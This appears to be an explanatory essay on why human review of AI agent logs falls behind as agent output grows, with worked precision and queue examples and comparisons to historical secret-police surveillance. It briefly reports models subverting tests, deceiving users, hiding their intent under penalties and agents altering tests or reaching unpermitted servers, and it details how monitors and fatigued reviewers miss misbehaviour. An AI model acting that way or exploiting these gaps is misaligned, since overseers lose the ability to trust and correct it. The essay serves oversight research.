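# The limits of monitoring AI when output exceeds review capacity

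## What is logged, what is screened and what is read

AI monitoring means recording what an AI system does and checking the record for errors, misuse or behaviour that its developer did not intend. It matters most for AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, running programs, editing files and looking things up with little or no human help. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic now use large numbers of agents to write their own software and to run experiments on new AI models. Computers can store nearly everything these agents do, but people can read only a small share of it, and that share shrinks as the agents do more work.

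### What an agent's log contains

A log is the stored record of what an AI system received, reasoned, did and produced. A chatbot's log may hold little more than a question and an answer, but an agent's log is much longer. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to find out why a piece of software fails one of its tests, and to fix it. The log starts with the request and the company's standing instructions, such as which files the agent may change. It then records each step as the agent opens the test, writes out some reasoning about the likely cause, runs a command, receives the output, edits a file and runs the test again. The agent may also start other agents, called subagents, for parts of the job, and each adds its own record. The log ends with the result, perhaps twenty changed lines of code and a short message reporting success. The full sequence, from instruction to result, is called a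 trajectory.

These logs are unusually informative because many current models work through a problem in ordinary language before they act, and developers can keep that text. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) describes using a second model to check this reasoning, which exposed models that subverted tests in coding tasks, deceived users or gave up when a problem was too hard. OpenAI also found that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most of the misbehaviour and led the models to hide their intent. The reasoning is therefore good evidence only while developers avoid training models to make it look innocent.

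In the engineer's case, the agent may have repaired the fault or altered the test so that it could no longer fail. The closing message is the same either way. A careful engineer might spot the altered test among the twenty lines. But if the agent had also tried, halfway through, to reach a server it had no permission to use, the finished code would show no trace of the attempt. An engineer who approves an agent's code will often have checked only the result, without reading the trajectory.

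### Recording, screening and reading

When a company says it monitors everything, it may mean recording, screening or reading, which involve very different amounts of attention. Recording covers the most. It lets investigators reconstruct events after something has gone wrong, but it does not alert anyone to a problem. Screening means that a monitor, which is an AI model or a simpler program, scores the logs for signs of misbehaviour. A monitor can cover millions of trajectories, but it catches only what it can recognise. A high enough score triggers an alert, which marks the case for closer examination. Reading means that a person examines the case and decides what happened. A company that says it monitors everything usually records and screens everything, but its staff read very little.

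IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's internal monitor had covered tens of millions of trajectories from the company's own coding agents in five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, which went to people for review, and many of those came from staff who were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level. If "tens of millions" means at least 20 million, these alerts sent at most one conversation in 20,000 to people. That figure shows how little a screening system can pass on, but it is not a complete count of human reading, because OpenAI's staff may well have read other logs for other reasons.

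Even recording and screening may not cover everything. OpenAI noted in *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) that its measurements of coding-agent use "cover most, but not all, usage", because the tools change so fast. It also listed wider monitoring coverage among its repairs after an incident with its agents that summer, which implies that the earlier coverage had gaps.

Screening may have several stages. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four automated layers that come before any human response, starting with probes of the model's internal activity and ending with an automated investigation. These layers greatly reduce how much people have to read, but a kind of misbehaviour that the early layers miss may never reach a person.

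### How fast the volume has grown

The most detailed public figures on volume come from OpenAI, which published several counts of its own agent use during 2026. *How agents are transforming work* (OpenAI, June 2026) measured output in tokens, the word fragments in which a language model writes. Among active users in the research department, median use in June was 56 times its level in November 2025. Codex, the company's coding agent, accounted for 99.8% of the output tokens that OpenAI's staff generated in a week. That share matters as much for oversight as the growth does, because an agent writes most of its text in intermediate steps that nobody has to read, while a chatbot's answer has at least one reader, the person who asked.

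OpenAI reported in September that, before June, the total running time of agents across its research organisation was below the total of human labour. By mid-August, the organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every workday of human labour. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), a newsletter's account of an update that OpenAI issued in November, put the October figure at 5.7 agent workdays per researcher per day. The two ratios have slightly different denominators, so the increase from 3.1 to 5.7 is approximate. At the October rate, a researcher who spent the whole workday watching agents in real time would see less than a fifth of their work.

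That researcher would also have to watch several agents at once. In October more than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running together. OpenAI's September figures include subagents as well as the agents a person started directly, and that person may know very little about what the subagents did. Use is also uneven, so the people who generate the most logs have the least time to spend on each. In June the heaviest 1% of Codex's daily users at the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day. In August the median researcher used over $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside customers, while a researcher at the 90th percentile used more than $7,000.

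The growth has also come in jumps. OpenAI's September report charted median daily spending per researcher. As the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) described the chart, spending was close to zero in February and about $150 in June, stayed level into July, then climbed steeply to roughly $600 by late August. He guessed that the climb began when staff gained access to the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. By October, according to The Rundown AI, the median had reached $2,400. Spending is an imperfect measure of the amount of text, since a more expensive model raises the bill without adding text to the log. But a sixteenfold rise in about four months is hard to explain by price alone, and a company that had hired enough reviewers for its volume in June would have been badly short of them by autumn.

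Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company was merging into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. It is a much fairer measure of the reviewer's burden, because reviewers have to read the poor lines as well as the good ones. In April 2026 alone, Claude delivered more than 800 fixes for one class of errors, which the engineer overseeing the work thought would have taken a human four years. Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck in AI development if people cannot review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

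Agent work is also spreading beyond the AI companies. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* found that the Codex agent produced 64% of the combined Codex and ChatGPT output tokens of its business customers in June 2026, though those customers are still some way behind OpenAI itself.

People also intervene less often while agents work. OpenAI reported in September that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention. According to The Rundown AI's summary, the November update estimated that agents completed such tasks without intervention 13% of the time in March and 35% in October. For tasks of two to four hours, the figure rose from 23% to 46%. Researchers had changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may explain some of the improvement. A person who intervenes is looking at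 the work in progress, so this informal check weakens as agents need less help.

### Review rate, base rate, recall and precision

Suppose a developer's agents complete 10 million trajectories a month. The developer logs all of them, its monitor screens all of them, and its staff read 10,000. The review rate, the share of logged cases that a person reads, is 0.1%. The volume is comparable to OpenAI's, where tens of millions of trajectories over five months average between 4 million and 20 million a month. The 10,000 trajectories read each month far exceed the roughly 1,000 moderate-severity alerts that OpenAI's monitor produced in all five months.

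Four more measures describe how common misbehaviour is and how well a check finds it. The right-hand column gives invented numbers for this one developer in one month.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How common the misbehaviour is among all cases | 1,000 of the 10 million trajectories contain misbehaviour: 1 in 10,000 |
| Recall | The share of real misbehaviour that a check catches | The monitor flags 800 of those 1,000: 80% |
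| False-positive rate | The share of harmless cases that a check wrongly flags | The monitor flags about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless trajectories: 0.1% |
| Precision | The share of alerts that turn out to be real misbehaviour | 800 of about 10,800 alerts are real: 7.4% |

Precision follows from the other three. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for recall and *f* for the false-positive rate,

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

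The numerator is the share of all trajectories that are bad and flagged, which is 0.8 × 0.0001, or 0.00008. The denominator is that share plus the share that are harmless and flagged, which is 0.001 × 0.9999, or about 0.001. Dividing gives 0.074.

More than nine in ten of this monitor's alerts are false, even though it wrongly flags only one harmless trajectory in a thousand. Harmless trajectories outnumber bad ones by 9,999 to 1, so even a tiny error rate among them produces far more false alerts than true ones. The 10,800 alerts also slightly exceed the 10,000 cases that the developer's staff can read. If misbehaviour were ten times rarer and the monitor no worse, only about 0.8% of its alerts would be correct.

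Precision is easier to measure than recall. A developer can estimate precision by reading a batch of alerts and counting the real ones, but recall depends on how many bad cases the monitor missed, which nobody has seen. Developers often test the monitor on known failures instead. Anthropic ran its automated code reviewer over past changes and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. That figure measures recall only for bugs that caused enough trouble for somebody to trace them. IT Brief UK reported a similar result from OpenAI, which said its monitor had flagged every interaction that its employees separately raised. This result has the same limit, because employees can report only what they notice, and the cases that matter most for recall may be ones that both they and the monitor missed.

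### Why secret police forces are a useful comparison

Outsiders have little chance of checking such figures against the logs, since AI companies publish totals and selected cases and keep the rest private. The secret police forces of the twentieth century could also collect far more than their officers could read. They had to decide whom to watch, which reports to believe and what to tell their political leaders. When several of the governments they served collapsed, enough files survived for historians to compare what a force had collected with what its officers noticed, passed upward and acted on. The comparison with AI developers concerns how information is handled, and does not imply that they share the aims of police forces that existed to repress their own citizens. The richest case is East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, the ruling communist party's secret police and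 intelligence service from 1950 until the regime fell in 1989 and 1990. It relied heavily on informers and left more than 100 kilometres of files, which reunified Germany opened to researchers and to the people the Stasi had watched.

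## Measuring review capacity and what happens when it runs out

Review capacity is the number of cases people can examine properly in a given time. For a month's work it is

capacity = *nh* / *t*,

where *n* is the number of reviewers, *h* is the hours each of them spends reading in the month, and *t* is the average time a case takes, in hours. Take the developer whose agents complete 10 million trajectories a month and whose staff read 10,000. At 12 minutes a trajectory, those 10,000 take 2,000 hours. A reviewer who reads for 160 hours a month gets through 800, so the developer needs about 13 full-time reviewers. Reading all 10 million would take 2 million hours and about 12,500 reviewers. That is roughly three and a half times the whole staff of Anthropic, which Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, put at more than 3,500.

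These estimates understate the number of reviewers needed. Nobody reads logs for every working hour of a month, and at a more realistic 100 hours, the 13 reviewers become 20 and the 12,500 become 20,000. Twelve minutes is also short. At 250 words a minute, a reviewer can read 3,000 words in that time, or about 4,000 tokens, which might cover a small coding task but only a fraction of a trajectory that runs for hours.

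The average review time is also easy to misjudge, because a few long cases can take up most of the total. If nine cases in ten take 5 minutes and the tenth takes 75, the mean is 12 minutes but the median is 5. A manager who timed a typical case and planned on 5 minutes would hire fewer than half the reviewers the work requires.

Anthropic has published an estimate of how long its employees would need to read everything their own Claude agents wrote in a week (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026, *How employment is changing at Anthropic*). *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) reports the results by department: 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and accounting, and 424 in engineering and research, which is more than the 168 hours in a week. The estimate assumes a reading speed of 250 words a minute and excludes time spent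 checking whether the output is correct.

### Why a backlog does not settle down

The monitor in the example produces about 10,800 alerts a month, and the developer's staff can close 10,000, so the backlog grows by 800 a month. After a year it reaches 9,600 cases, and a new alert waits nearly a month for review. If the agents did twice as much work and the alerts doubled too, the backlog would grow by 11,600 a month. Starting from an empty queue, it would reach about 139,000 cases after a year, and a new alert would wait almost 14 months. The queue has no natural limit, because its length doesn't slow the agents or speed up the reviewers.

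Delays begin before arrivals reach capacity. Alerts come in bursts, and reviewers cannot use idle time from a quiet hour to handle a later burst. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, with one reviewer and random arrival and reading times, the average number of cases waiting or under review is *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of the reviewer's time that the work fills. The average is 4 cases at 80%, 19 at 95% and 99 at 99%. A manager who keeps reviewers fully busy will therefore have a growing backlog even if arrivals match capacity on average.

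A manager with too many cases to review can let them wait, have reviewers read faster, have them read fewer cases, or add capacity by hiring or automating. Waiting does little harm if the cases are minor. But while an alert sits in the queue, an agent may repeat the same misbehaviour, and engineers may build on the code it produced. If agents have to stop until someone approves their work, the company loses their output in the meantime, so the pressure on reviewers to approve grows as the queue gets longer.

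Reading cases faster is harder to notice than reading fewer of them. Cutting review time from twelve minutes to six per case doubles nominal capacity and raises the number of cases marked as reviewed, but reviewers miss more, and the count of closed cases doesn't include what they missed. Reading fewer cases maintains the standard of each review, but the results then depend heavily on how the manager picks the cases.

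Hiring more reviewers preserves both coverage and care, but its cost rises with volume. If cases multiplied as fast as OpenAI's spending on agents, which grew sixteenfold in about four months, a team of 13 would have to grow to about 200 in that time, and the experienced reviewers would spend much of it training new ones instead of reading cases. Automated review can grow that quickly, but it has its own blind spots, and people who no longer read the cases are unlikely to find them.

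### How one company coped with twice the load

One software company did all of these things within about a year. In June 2025 its chief technology officer asked engineers to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before they join the shared codebase. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Ten months after the announcement, output per developer had roughly doubled. Total volume reached 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer's load doubled.

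Delays appeared first. The 90th-percentile time from first commit to merge rose during 2025 to a peak of about 66 hours, then fell in early 2026 because more changes merged without a written comment from a human reviewer. For changes that did receive one, the 90th percentile peaked at about 114 hours and then stayed around 73, still above the roughly 63 hours from before the surge.

Reviewers also gave many changes less attention. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment as before. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share with automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

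Despite this, the share of pull requests that reverted (undid) earlier changes fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with bug fixes than with new features. These results are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. One hopeful explanation is that much of the lost human review had been catching little, and the automated reviewers caught most of what mattered.

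It is much weaker evidence of how good the remaining review was. Engineers revert a change only after someone notices a fault, and fewer people were now reading the code. A security hole or a tangled design can go unnoticed for far longer than two weeks. He and colleagues accept that they cannot rule out a loss of quality, and warn that developers may have labelled the safer changes as AI-written. Reverts also don't show how the agent behaved while producing the code, which matters for agent oversight.

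The study also found evidence that reviewers did not simply approve AI-written code without scrutiny. Compared with other changes by the same developer in the same month, and allowing for size, AI-written changes drew about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge once a person had started reviewing them. Most of the decline came from changes that no person read and from the growing number of approvals without comment.

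Evidence from open-source projects is similarly mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) measured how often someone other than the author formally reviewed pull requests in the public AI repositories of 224 organisations. The rate for changes without signs of AI use held at about 80%. The rate for AI-assisted changes was typically 8.1 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people accounted for it. Among "fleet operators", a group with especially heavy automation, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests produced by a person working with AI closed without any explicit review. Those from contributors with little ownership of the code went through faster and with less scrutiny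 than those from core members, the reverse of what one would expect if reviewers focused on the riskiest changes.

### People miss more when there is less to find

A reviewer with enough time will still miss things, and will miss a larger share of them when they are rare. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published the best-known demonstration in *Nature* in 2005, using an artificial version of airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. Later experiments reproduced the effect with letters, road hazards, mammograms and pictures of skin lesions. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained searchers can miss 40% or more of targets when 10% of images or fewer contain one.

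Training does not remove the low-prevalence effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport security officers, who routinely search for rare things. Breast screening in North America, for example, finds three or four cancers per 1,000 women.

Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. Older research on vigilance found that people overlook rare signals, but those signals appeared only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image stays in view until the searcher moves on, so the searcher could have looked longer. The same is true of a log. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, some misses in some experiments turned out to be slips of the hand, because people get so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the key too soon. Someone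 who has to write a sentence about each log is less likely to make that mistake. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, tested 60 people with targets in 10% or 50% of displays and attributed most misses of rare targets to mind wandering. If they are right, log reviewers have no similar protection against the main cause of misses.

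Wolfe's group later tried seven remedies, including making people slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also raised the number of false alarms.

All of these experiments used images, and following an agent's reasoning is a different task, so the 30% is not a measured miss rate for logs, but it illustrates how much reviewers could miss. In the worked example, 7.4% of the monitor's alerts are real, which is within the range where searchers did badly. Staff who read 10,000 of the 10,800 alerts would see about 740 of the 800 real cases that the monitor flagged. If they missed 30% of those, the monitoring programme as a whole would catch about 520 of the month's 1,000 bad trajectories, even though the developer could truthfully report that its monitor had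 a recall of 80%.

### Approval fatigue

Agents can also ask for review one step at a time. For a long time, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users to approve each command or file change by default. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue", where people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The best public data come from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users approve 97% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't show that they review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful user would approve nearly all of them. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, which is more telling because they evidently do push back when the question is large enough to think about.

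Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who did not know what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers worked in a mock environment with no project of their own to lose, which probably made them less careful than they would be at their jobs. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing the prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The experiment cannot separate tiredness from the rare-target effect, since a long run of harmless prompts both tires people and leads them to expect another harmless one. Even with these reservations, a 5% refusal rate is too low for the prompts to work as a safeguard in long sessions.

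Many users had already found ways to avoid permission prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without a prompt, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that overseeing agents does more than tire people and that "oversight degrades the overseer". The user of an agent has to pursue a goal, follow a plan of many steps, judge each action as an expert would and foresee what might go wrong, all while text arrives faster than anyone can read it. People cope by taking shortcuts. Experienced developers treat an agent's stated plan as a reliable guide to what it will do, or assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. Meanwhile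 they get less practice at the work itself, which makes them worse at judging it. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described this as an irony of automation, in which operators become less prepared to step in when a machine fails as the machine gets better.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe how the problem could reinforce itself. Developers often train and evaluate models on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries and easily skimmed plans, which would further weaken later reviews. This feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper argues a position using other people's studies, many of them about chatbots or older kinds of automation. Critics could fairly reply that people learned when to trust search engines and will learn the same about agents. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people evaluate a search engine's results, whereas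 they authorise an agent's actions, and that agents are changing too quickly for habits to keep up. Anthropic's experiment supports their claim that attention fades within a session. Whether reviewers lose skill over months of supervising agents is much less certain.

If reviewers' attention declines with use, asking for approval more often can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes this argument by comparing a reviewer who gets five requests with one who is on the three-hundredth. As a rough calculation from Anthropic's figures, suppose that a person who sees every command catches 5% of the dangerous ones late in a long session, while a person who sees only a filtered list catches 17% of the dangerous ones on it. Filtering then catches more dangerous commands overall if the filter sends the reviewer more than 5/17, or about 29%, of them. That is a low threshold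 for a filter, although catching 17% is still a poor result. Attackers can also exploit this weakness. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down with requests or to reassure them with harmless-looking summaries.

### Supervision takes time from the same people

The time available for review also shrinks as agents multiply, because the people best able to read the logs are often the ones running the agents. Wilmers and colleagues found that "meta-work" rose from 10% to 22% of Anthropic employees' interactive Claude sessions. The rise took six months, according to Neely (2026) in *Human oversight wears out the overseer (Marek Kowalkiewicz)*. The share was 29% in the infrastructure group.

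Meta-work includes managing other agents, writing their standing instructions and building monitors, as well as checking what they produce. The 22% figure also counts sessions, not hours, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's staff spend 22% of their time checking agents. Some meta-work is meant to avoid reading altogether, such as setting up one agent to sort other agents' requests. An engineer in the study explained why that might be useful by comparing the agents to a group of children in which one wants a juice box opened as urgently as another wants help with a bleeding finger.

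The study also found that agents spent 80% of elapsed session time waiting for a person. Neely rightly objects that this counts someone going home for the night as a bottleneck. An idle agent isn't necessarily a problem, and for oversight it may be better than one that keeps working while no one reviews its output. But a company that treats the 80% as waste will want to shorten the wait, and the quickest way to do that is to approve work sooner.

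### Signs that review has become a formality

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents produce more than the people overseeing them can review, and warns that this can happen long before any failure gets past review. Managers therefore have to monitor the review process itself. Mitchell and colleagues suggest tracking review time, disagreement, requests for evidence, and planted errors that reviewers miss. Two more possible signs come from the company that He and colleagues studied and from Anthropic's data on permission rules.

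| Sign | What to compare | Possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Too little time per case | Reviewers' total hours against cases closed and the length of the logs | Cases have become shorter |
| Hard cases take no longer than easy ones | Review time on long or risky trajectories against the rest | Good tools pick out the relevant passages |
| Reviewers stop disagreeing | Rejections early and late in a shift, and from month to month | The agents have improved |
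| Reviewers stop asking questions | Comments and requests for evidence when the stakes are high | The case files have become more complete |
| The queue speeds up without more staff | Waiting time against the share of cases with a substantive review | Fewer cases need one |
| People go around the check | Standing permissions and sessions with checks switched off | The agents work in a sealed environment |
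| Reviewers miss planted errors | Known errors caught against known errors inserted | The planted errors were unrealistic |

Time per case is the easiest measure to start with because most managers already have the figures. Thirteen reviewers who each work 160 hours a month have 2,080 hours in total. If they report closing 30,000 cases in a month, they spent an average of about four minutes on each, enough time to read roughly 1,000 words. If the average log is 10,000 words long, they left most of the text unread, even in cases they marked as reviewed.

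The other signs are more ambiguous and are most useful in combination. A falling rejection rate, for example, could mean that the agents are making fewer mistakes or that the reviewers have given up. Planted errors can help to tell the two apart, because the manager knows how many there are. Having a second person re-read some closed cases also helps.

Mitchell and colleagues caution that such measurement is also workplace surveillance, and that people adapt to whatever a manager counts. A reviewer whose pay depends on minutes per case can leave a log open over lunch. The numbers are more likely to stay accurate if a bad month leads to a shorter queue, a break or a change of task instead of a penalty for the reviewer.

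## Deciding how much to collect: what overloaded secret police did

When reviewers fall behind, their manager can also ask whether the organisation is collecting too much. It can record everything, because nobody knows in advance which log an investigation will need, or collect only what somebody can use. Secret police forces and intelligence agencies have tried versions of both. The Stasi kept enlarging its staff and its files until East Germany collapsed. Nazi Germany's Gestapo stayed small and relied heavily on accusations from the public. China's government enrols millions of ordinary people as part-time informers. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, has gathered more data than some of its own analysts thought useful.

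### How large the Stasi became

When it collapsed, the Stasi had 91,015 full-time employees and about 173,000 informers, together roughly one in 50 East Germans aged 18 to 80 (Bruce 2014, in *The Stasi at Home and Abroad*). It had one employee for every 180 inhabitants, compared with one for every 595 for the Soviet KGB (Jedlitschka 2012, in *The Lives of Others*).

The organisation expanded continuously from the mid-1960s. Gieseke, writing in the same volume as Bruce, reports that district offices, the lowest tier, had an average of 30 officers in 1972, more than 40 in 1982 and nearly 50 in 1989. The central bureaucracy grew much faster, even though the district offices ran more than half of all informers.

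Historians disagree about how many informers the Stasi had. DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) reported that Helmut Müller-Enbergs, a leading expert, had raised the estimate for 1989 from 174,000 to 189,000, with 620,000 over the Stasi's whole existence. *The Stasi Files Unveiled* adds that the number of informers fell slightly during the 1980s after a long rise. In 2013 Ilko-Sascha Kowalczuk, a historian at the Stasi archive, argued that 190,000 was far too high. According to Spiekermann's *The Stasi and the HV A*, Kowalczuk held that the Stasi had counted some people twice and that recruiters under pressure had exaggerated their results. He pointed to an internal report to Erich Mielke, the minister who ran the Stasi, that listed 109,281 informers in 1988. His critics accused him of downplaying the Stasi and said that a count of everyone who passed information to any state body would be far higher.

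Part of this dispute may be about who counts as an informer. Bruce's total of 173,000 includes about 30,000 people who only lent the Stasi a room for secret meetings. Another 33,300 reported on society in general terms, and most of them held official positions that made their loyalties obvious to their neighbours. Without these two groups, the total is about 109,700, which is very close to the figure in Mielke's report. An AI developer's count of its running monitors could cause similar confusion if some of them only pass data along and others watch for nothing in particular.

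### Files, and the cards that made them findable

The Stasi left about 111 kilometres of written records. Matthews (2017), in *How the Stasi archive handles potentially incriminating information*, compares this with 300 kilometres for the entire German state since 1870. About 51 kilometres came from the Stasi's own archives, according to Soutschek (2025), in *From scraps of paper to mountains of files*. The other 60 came unsorted from employees' offices in 1990. More than half of the collection therefore lay outside the central archive, though it wasn't necessarily a backlog of unread paper, since officers keep the files they are working on close at hand.

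An officer could find things in this mass because the Stasi also kept card indexes, which take up 12 of the 111 kilometres of shelving and contain some 39 million cards. The central index covered six million people, including about a million West Germans. An officer could look up a name in it to learn whether the ministry had a file on that person and where to find it. To handle so many cards, clerks at headquarters used motorised cabinets that brought the trays to them. The files themselves ranged from a few pages on a routine security check to more than a hundred volumes on one person.

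Staffing figures give a rough idea of how many people all this support required. Kowalczuk estimated that 40,000 to 50,000 of the Stasi's 90,000 or so employees were actively engaged in surveillance. In the rural district of Perleberg, which Bruce studied closely, 24 of the 53 employees in 1989 did surveillance work, and most of the others were clerks or guards. These figures suggest about one support employee for each person who gathered information, though they don't separate filing from guard duty. The Stasi also wrote guidelines on the quality of evidence, trained its staff in them and checked the results. It introduced computers from the late 1960s.

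The Stasi left no instructions for its card indexes, a weakness that became obvious only after the staff had gone. Archivists had to figure out how the indexes worked by studying the files. By 2011, two decades after they began, about 86% of the records were ready for use.

### What the informers produced

Stasi officers in Perleberg held 2,430 meetings with informers in 1984 and 2,787 in 1987, and in both years the informers wrote more than 5,000 reports. With about 24 officers, that is roughly 210 reports a year per officer, or four a week. That is a manageable number to read, so if the Stasi had more information than it could handle, the problem did not begin with these officers. They spent their time obtaining the reports. Each officer held more than 100 meetings a year, and also had to find new informers, research their backgrounds and win them over.

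The district's own review in 1987 gives some idea of what this effort achieved. At least 40% of its monitoring operations had begun with intercepted mail or with tips from "contact persons", such as school principals and factory managers, who talked to the Stasi without being registered informers. The district's informers, who numbered more than 600, therefore accounted for at most 60%. The proportions were similar in 1955, when 30% to 50% of the Stasi's major operations still started from anonymous tips, even though it had doubled its informer network in two years.

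Bruce blames the Stasi's habit of treating security as a "numbers game". Officers kept spreadsheets of their informers and meetings, and earned promotions and bonuses partly for recruiting. One officer's superiors recommended him for promotion, noting that he averaged more meetings than anyone else in the district. These incentives encouraged officers to choose whoever was easiest to recruit. Roughly half of all informers belonged to the ruling party, compared with only one adult in five. The leadership objected that people would be careful what they said in front of known party members, but officers kept recruiting them.

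Douglas Selvage, a historian at the archive, told Matthews that some people signed up as informers but never reported on anybody, and others attended their meetings but said only nice things. Even a dense network could fail. In the 1960s the Stasi spent years trying to find out who was painting hostile graffiti in the village of Dabel, once on the local policeman's house. A historian later identified 46 informers among the villagers, but the Stasi never broke what its officers took to be a wall of silence.

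But some of the informer network's value to the regime came from fear, which the number of useful reports does not measure. People who suspected that any colleague might be an informer watched what they said, and Gieseke notes that even a failed recruitment attempt reminded the target that the Stasi was there.

### The Gestapo's reliance on denunciations

Before the war, the Gestapo had only about 7,000 employees for a population more than three times East Germany's, or fewer than one for every 7,000 people. The Stasi's total also included bodyguards, passport inspectors and cleaners, but its surveillance staff alone was about twenty times the size of the Gestapo relative to population.

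The historian Robert Gellately showed that such a small force could reach so far because many Germans denounced neighbours, colleagues and relatives without being asked, so the Gestapo could wait for reports to come in. Karl-Heinz Reuband later qualified this picture by stressing that the vast majority of Germans denounced nobody. Eric Johnson found that the Gestapo took more initiative against certain groups than Gellately's account suggested. The Gestapo probably relied on the public for ordinary cases so that it could use its own officers against the people it most wanted to find.

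Accusations are easy to collect but can take a lot of work to check, and many came from personal grudges. Nazi officials complained about malicious accusers and threatened to punish them. The Stasi had the same problem with tips in its early years. In the district of Gransee in the late 1950s, a 70-year-old man reported his cleaning lady as a Western spy. Officers investigated for a year before concluding that he wanted revenge because she had refused a physical relationship with him. Another case, against a physical education teacher accused of associating with former Nazis, lasted two years and turned out to stem from a personality clash.

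The Stasi obtained these tips with almost no effort, but its officers then spent months dealing with them. A developer that invites employees or users to report bad behaviour by its agents will face a milder version of this problem. People report what annoys or alarms them, which may be quite different from what matters. But they also notice things that no one thought to build a monitor for, and the developer can usually check a complaint against the log in minutes.

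### China's millions of informers

The political scientist Minxin Pei's book *The Sentinel State* has the most detailed public estimates for China. The government publishes no national totals, so he pieced his estimates together from local government yearbooks. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Minxin Pei* (2024), he estimates that the most general category of informers makes up 0.7% to 1.1% of the population, or 9.8 to 15.4 million people. The police also run their own networks. These figures count people on the rolls, so they are a poor guide to how much each person reports.

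Pei told Cheung (2024), in *Minxin Pei on China's Surveillance State*, that only about 3% of what general informers supply is "enemy intelligence", meaning information about dissidents, banned religious groups and the like. The other 97% concerns what is going on in society. Some of this is useful because it helps officials see where trouble may be developing. But a department that enrolled informers mainly to catch political opponents would have to sort through more than thirty reports, on average, to find one about them.

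The specialised police informers have more specific assignments. According to a police gazette from Shaanxi province, about 10% infiltrate suspected gangs, dissident groups and underground churches, and 40% watch places such as railway stations and libraries. The other half tell their handlers whatever they hear.

China also keeps its formal secret police small. At East Germany's ratio of secret police to population, it would need about 8.5 million secret police officers, but its uniformed police total only about 2 million. It spreads the work among universities, neighbourhood committees and state companies. It also steps up surveillance around politically sensitive dates, when a team of five may watch a single person. Pei regards this system as better organised and more economical than the Stasi.

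China's two surveillance watch lists cover between 7.3 and 12.7 million people, slightly under 1% of the population. Minxin Pei thinks the system could still become overwhelmed if economic trouble doubled that number. In an Asia Experts Forum interview about his book *The Sentinel State*, he said that officers already dislike one of the lists because of the labour and paperwork. Only about 3% of the people on that list count as political threats.

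Pei thinks the system's greatest limitation is that it watches known threats and cannot foresee unknown ones. The protests against Covid lockdowns in late 2022 took Beijing by surprise, but he attributes this partly to slow decisions. The protests began on a Saturday, when many officials were off duty, and officials in Shanghai had to wait for instructions from the capital, a delay that more informers would not have shortened.

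### Complaints inside the NSA

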